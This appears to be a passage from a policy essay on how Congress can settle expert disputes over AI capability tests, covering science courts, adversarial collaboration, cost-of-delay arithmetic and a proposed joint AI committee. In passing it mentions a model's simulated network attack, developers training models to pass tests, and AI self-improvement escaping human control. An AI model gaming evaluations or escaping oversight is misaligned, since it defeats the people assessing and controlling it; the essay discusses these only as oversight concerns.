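Even an assessment that arrives in time may not end the argument. The developer may say that the testers used its model badly, and outside experts may read the same results in opposite ways. An ordinary hearing is a poor way to resolve such disputes, because two experts can contradict each other all morning without anyone finding out exactly where they differ. Discussion in less formal meetings tends to wander. When a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics in 2026, members asked about AI-made pornographic images of real people, military models that might refuse to kill, and AI's energy use, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*. Members may well have learned a lot, but nobody could settle a disputed test result in a conversation that broad.

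### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a better way to bring scientific disputes before politicians. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), he was concerned that many public decisions mix a scientific question with a moral or political one, and that officials often have to decide before scientists agree. He distrusted the usual advisory committee because its members had often made up their minds and did not answer to the public. He wanted to separate the facts from the policy and the judges from the advocates, and then publish the findings. Journalists called his idea the science court.

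A task force set up under President Ford worked out a procedure in 1976:

1. Each side lists the factual claims its case depends on.
2. The other side accepts or challenges each claim, and the accepted ones go straight into the record.
3. Advocates cross-examine each other about the rest, in front of scientists from neighbouring fields who have no part in the dispute.
4. The judges publish what is known and unknown, without recommending a policy. Their findings stand only until new evidence appears.

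Mazur (1993), a sociologist who helped draft the proposal, describes what happened next in *The Science Court*. About 250 people attended a meeting on the proposal in Virginia in September 1976, where its most famous critic, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, endorsed a trial run. By January, the leaders of the main scientific societies had endorsed one too. Jimmy Carter then replaced Ford, and the new White House had other priorities. People later suggested a science court for a dispute over a power line in Minnesota, but it was never held. Jurs found that nobody ever tested the full procedure on a major issue.

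Mazur and Kantrowitz did run smaller versions at universities. In one, Mazur refereed between scientists who disagreed about whether high-voltage power lines endangered health. They had testified at the same hearings for years without ever discussing their disagreements directly. He asked the scientists who feared the lines for a list of factual claims and sent it to their opponents, who replied that the claims were vague and untestable. The first group rewrote the list, and their opponents thought it much better. Mazur stopped there, without holding a debate or appointing judges, because he could already see that the factual issues could be isolated.

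### Objections to the court

Critics called the plan "profoundly naïve, internally inconsistent, and inherently unworkable", and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. They feared that a panel called a "court" would issue official truths. The judges' findings would not have been binding, but a politician could easily have presented them as final.

Other critics argued that nobody can separate facts from values. Mazur answers that he never had serious trouble doing so. People could ask whether leaking chemicals had made the residents of Love Canal ill, whatever they thought the government should do for the residents. Whether a biology graduate can grow a virus with a model's help is a factual question of the same kind. The choice of which users to ask about can still decide which side looks right, so the committee should specify the users in the charge.

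The adversarial format put some scientists off. In The Scientist's *Science Court*, a participant in a science court organised to advise the World Bank on global warming says he or she came away "much discouraged" by how litigious it was. Judges in American lawsuits over silicone breast implants chose a calmer method and appointed panels of neutral experts, which worked because there were studies for them to review. The Scientist's *Expert Witnesses* reports that the panels found no evidence that the implants caused disease throughout the body.

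The most damaging objection came from Mazur's own trials. The opponents agreed on far more than anyone had expected, and existing data could not resolve any of the few disputes that remained. Judges would have had nothing to decide, so he would now leave them out and keep the referee.

He also noticed that the side losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be prodded. A developer facing no new law would probably decline, so a committee may need a subpoena or a clause in its access agreement to get the developer's scientists to take part.

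### How to run the hearing

A committee can use the part of the science court that worked, which was separating agreed facts from disputed ones. Two weeks before the hearing, a referee accepted by both the assessor and the developer would collect each side's factual claims, pass them to the other side, and produce one page of agreed facts and one of disputed facts. For Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, the agreed page would have included that the model completed an attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts and that the network had no defenders. The disputed page would have included whether the model could get past a competent security team.

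The experts should then testify together, as they often do in Australian courts. There, expert witnesses meet beforehand, write a joint report, and sit side by side while the judge asks each to respond to the other. Members of Congress may lack the background to question them closely, but House rules already let a committee give each party's staff up to half an hour to question a witness, so one well-briefed aide could pursue a single point fully.

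The committee should end the hearing by asking each expert what evidence would change their mind. If two of them name the same experiment, the committee should consider paying for it.

### Agreeing on a test first

Opponents can also design that experiment together and write down in advance what each possible result would mean. Psychologists call this adversarial collaboration, a method that Daniel Kahneman did much to promote.

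Neuroscientists used this method to test two rival theories of consciousness. Supporters of each theory committed to predictions about brain activity, and independent laboratories tested those predictions on 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories. Neither camp abandoned its theory, but outsiders could see which predictions had failed.

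Suppose a developer claims that its model can break into hospital networks, and security experts doubt it. The two sides could agree to test the model on a copy of a real hospital's network, with defenders on duty, a budget, and 50 attempts. Five or more successes would support the claim, none would count against it, and one to four would leave the question open. They should also state in the agreement that, by the rule of three, 50 failures would still allow a success rate of up to about 6 per cent. An independent tester should approve the design, because the two sides might choose a test that suits them both, such as one too small to prove either side wrong.

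The method helps much less with long-range forecasts. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. At the end, the median worried participant still put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 per cent, while the median sceptic put it at about 0.1 per cent.

| Dispute | Better method | Reason |
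|---|---|---|
| Can this model break into a defended network? | Adversarial collaboration | The two sides can create the missing data in weeks |
| Does it help novices with laboratory work? | Adversarial collaboration, if the vote can wait | A trial takes months |
| How much has AI sped up a developer's research? | Science-court hearing with a referee | The evidence is in past records, and people disagree about how to read it |
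| Will models automate AI research within two years? | Referee's lists, plus dated forecasts | No test today can settle it |
| How much risk is acceptable? | A vote | Experts have no special authority on it |

### Deciding while still in doubt

Often the committee has to vote before anyone has run the test. Members can at least work out whether waiting for it is worthwhile.

Suppose the assessors give a claim a 30 per cent chance of being true, and members measure harm in whatever units they choose. A restriction would do 20 units of harm whether or not the claim is true. If the claim is true, never acting would do 100 units of harm, and acting late would do 5 units for each month of delay.

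Acting now costs 20, while never acting costs 30 on average (0.3 × 100). If no study is available, the committee should therefore act, even though the claim is probably false. On these figures, acting is the better choice whenever the chance that the claim is true is above 20 per cent.

Now suppose that a perfect study would take *m* months. If it confirms the claim, Congress pays for the restriction and the delay. If it refutes the claim, Congress pays nothing. The average cost is:

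0.3 × (20 + 5*m*) = 6 + 1.5*m*

That is less than 20 as long as *m* is below 9.3, so waiting pays only up to about nine months.

Real studies make mistakes. Take one that confirms 80 per cent of true claims and, wrongly, 10 per cent of false ones. If Congress follows its verdict, there is a 24 per cent chance of acting late on a true claim, a 6 per cent chance of missing one and suffering the full harm, and a 7 per cent chance of paying for a needless restriction:

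0.24 × (20 + 5*m*) + 0.06 × 100 + 0.07 × 20 = 12.2 + 1.2*m*

| Study | Average cost | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 6 + 1.5*m* | 9.3 months |
| Confirms 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones | 12.2 + 1.2*m* | 6.5 months |
| Confirms 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones | 21.2 + 0.9*m* | None |

The weakest study isn't worth having, even if it arrives tomorrow, because its result should not change the decision. Even after a reassuring result, the claim would still have a 22 per cent chance of being true, which is high enough to justify acting.

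A quick, rough assessment can also be more useful than a slower, more accurate one. If the 80 per cent study takes six months, the average cost is 19.4, barely less than acting now. A one-month test that confirms 70 per cent of true claims and wrongly confirms 15 per cent of false ones lowers the cost to about 16.4.

Members will disagree about the figures, but this may matter less than they expect. A member who puts the harm at 50 instead of 100 would rather do nothing, at an average cost of 15, than act now. She should still accept a perfect study that takes less than six months. With a three-month study, the average cost would fall to 10.5, so she and a colleague who wants to act today should both vote for it.

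A temporary restriction may be better still. Waiting causes an average loss of 1.5 a month, so a measure that prevents the harm while the study runs is worthwhile if it causes a smaller monthly loss. The calculation is very different if a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards, and a study that arrives even a day late loses most of its value.

The think tank IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds evidence of rapid progress toward fully automating AI research, but much less understanding of how far that would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. It still recommends some preparatory steps. That is reasonable if the steps impose little burden, since such precautions are worth taking at a much lower probability of harm than burdensome ones.

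### Making an answer hard to bury

Officials have several ways to neutralise a finding. The Energy Department first answered the polygraph review by proposing to keep its programme, NNSA released JASON's plutonium summary with the findings blanked out, and in 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. A committee can guard against all of these in the law or contract that orders an assessment:

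> The assessor shall send its report to the chair and the senior minority member by 1 June and mark any unfinished part. The report shall include an unclassified summary that answers each question in the charge. Anyone who wants a passage removed from the public version shall, within 15 days, give a written reason for removing it. Any member of the assessing panel may attach a signed dissent. The committee shall publish the summary, the dissents and the reasons for redactions by 1 July. By 1 August, the head of the responsible agency shall state in writing whether the agency accepts each main finding and what it will do. If the agency rejects a finding, it shall give its evidence and show any secret evidence to the assessors who hold clearances.

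Requiring a reason for each passage makes it tedious to black out a whole page, and gives members something specific to challenge.

Dissents preserve a minority's view in case it turns out to be right. After the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman insisted on adding his own appendix to the official commission's report. He wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. A panel writing by consensus might have settled on a phrase like "significant risk". Dissents also give the losing side something to quote, so the clause should require each dissenter to identify the finding they reject and the evidence that would settle the disagreement.

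The duty to reply has a good precedent in transport. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order changes. By law, the transportation secretary must answer each of its recommendations within 90 days, say whether the department will adopt it, and explain any refusal. The board has said that recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations. British ministers are expected to answer select committee reports within two months, though only by convention.

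Congress can withhold money from an agency that misses its deadline. In its defence act of December 2025, it withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the defence secretary's office until the Pentagon handed over overdue reports and videos of strikes on boats. Members of Congress are much more likely to use a small penalty like this than a large one.

### Rules that a finding sets off

Congress could go further and decide in advance what will happen if an assessor finds a dangerous capability. Developers would then know the rule, and Congress wouldn't have to assemble a majority during a crisis.

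American food law shows how this can go wrong. A 1958 clause required the Food and Drug Administration to ban any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, leaving it no room to consider the dose or the species. In 1977 Canadian researchers reported bladder tumours in rats fed large amounts of saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on sale in the United States. The agency proposed a ban, the public protested, and Congress suspended the ban within months. Scientists later concluded that the tumours arose in a way that did not apply to humans.

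An automatic rule also puts pressure on whoever makes the finding. Suppose the law had halted Anthropic's training as soon as METR found that the company's progress had doubled in speed. The difference between an estimate of 1.9 and one of 2.1 would have been worth billions of dollars to Anthropic, and METR would have known this while choosing its baseline. An assessor in that position may lower its estimate to keep its access, or raise it for fear of missing a disaster. The developer also has more reason to train its models for the test.

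Smaller steps reduce the pressure. For example, a central estimate above 1.5 might require monthly reports, and one above 2 might require a second assessor. A temporary limit would follow only if both assessors put the estimate above 2. Missing a report should also have consequences, or the developer could avoid a bad finding by delaying the test.

Congress can't give its own staff the final decision to restrict a model. A 1985 budget law made spending cuts depend on a report by the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Supreme Court struck that part down the next year because he was doing an executive job and Congress could remove him from office. GAO can report that a model has crossed a threshold, but an executive official or a new law has to impose the restriction.

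A finding could instead force a vote. Brookings' *Congressional Super Committees* notes that legislators have used guaranteed votes for decades to commit themselves to acting on work they have delegated. In the best-known success, an independent commission listed military bases to close, and the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. For AI, Congress could draft the restriction now and promise a vote on it within 15 days of a confirmed finding. Assessors would still feel some pressure, but less than if their report alone could stop a product.

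### The proposal for a joint committee on AI

Someone in Congress has to receive these findings and act on them. AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate, and after Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, several Democrats proposed a new committee on AI.

*Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Senator Ben Ray Luján asked for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI in September. On 19 November, Hickenlooper (2026) put a similar idea to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the rivals for Senate majority leader. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen answered with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee drawn from both chambers. The same month, the Center for American Progress argued in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* for such a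 committee to deal with the danger of automated AI research. On 7 December, Slotkin (2026) called for a joint committee "with full power to pass laws", as Congress had for nuclear energy in the 1940s.

Only the full House and Senate can pass laws, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came unusually close to having that power because it could send bills to both floors. The law also required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". A committee on AI with the same right to information would have learned from officials, not from a newspaper, that CAISI's reports had been halted. But the atomic committee also became a champion of the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

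More recent joint committees have done badly. Congress created one in August 2011 to cut the deficit by $1.5 trillion. It guaranteed the committee's bill a vote without amendments and arranged automatic cuts in case of failure. Budget Counsel's *Joint Committees of Congress* records that the members gave up in November without a bill that a majority of them could support. Roll Call's *Mixed Records of Success for Joint Committees* (2011) had warned of difficulty, because Republican leaders had vowed to appoint nobody who favoured raising revenue and Democrats had threatened to appoint nobody who would change entitlement benefits.

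The AI proposals show signs of the same problem. Before any committee has heard the evidence, Van Hollen wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors) that could escape human control, and Hickenlooper wants to consider a ban. Hickenlooper's letter also recommended his committee as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". Republicans who read it will be less inclined to accept the committee's findings, and Democrats may need their votes to create it. A resolution creating a joint committee would not need the president's signature, but opponents could filibuster it in the Senate. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, and Hickenlooper expects Democrats to have at most 56 seats.

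*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) instead proposes a commission of legislators, former officials, developers and independent experts, with six months to make its first report. Baird's four questions concern the government's role, developers' duties, information sharing and alliances abroad. A commission could answer those well, but it would be the wrong body to judge whether a particular model has a particular capability. The six-month schedule is also optimistic, given that the Rumsfeld Commission took nearly 16 months to hold its first meeting.

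A joint committee would be useful for receiving findings. Like OTA's board, it should have equal numbers from each party. It should also have a few technical staff with clearances and the right to bring a bill to both floors after a confirmed finding. It can't assess the claims itself, because its members would be politicians with positions to defend and would depend on developers for evidence as much as any other committee does. Van Hollen recognises this, since his plan would also make independent evaluation compulsory and bring back OTA.

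The greater risk is that Congress will use the new committee as a reason to postpone everything else. Hiring the committee's staff could take months, while the FRONTIER Act and the House bill on CAISI need only votes. Baird would require embedded reviewers and government safety reviews immediately rather than wait for her own commission.
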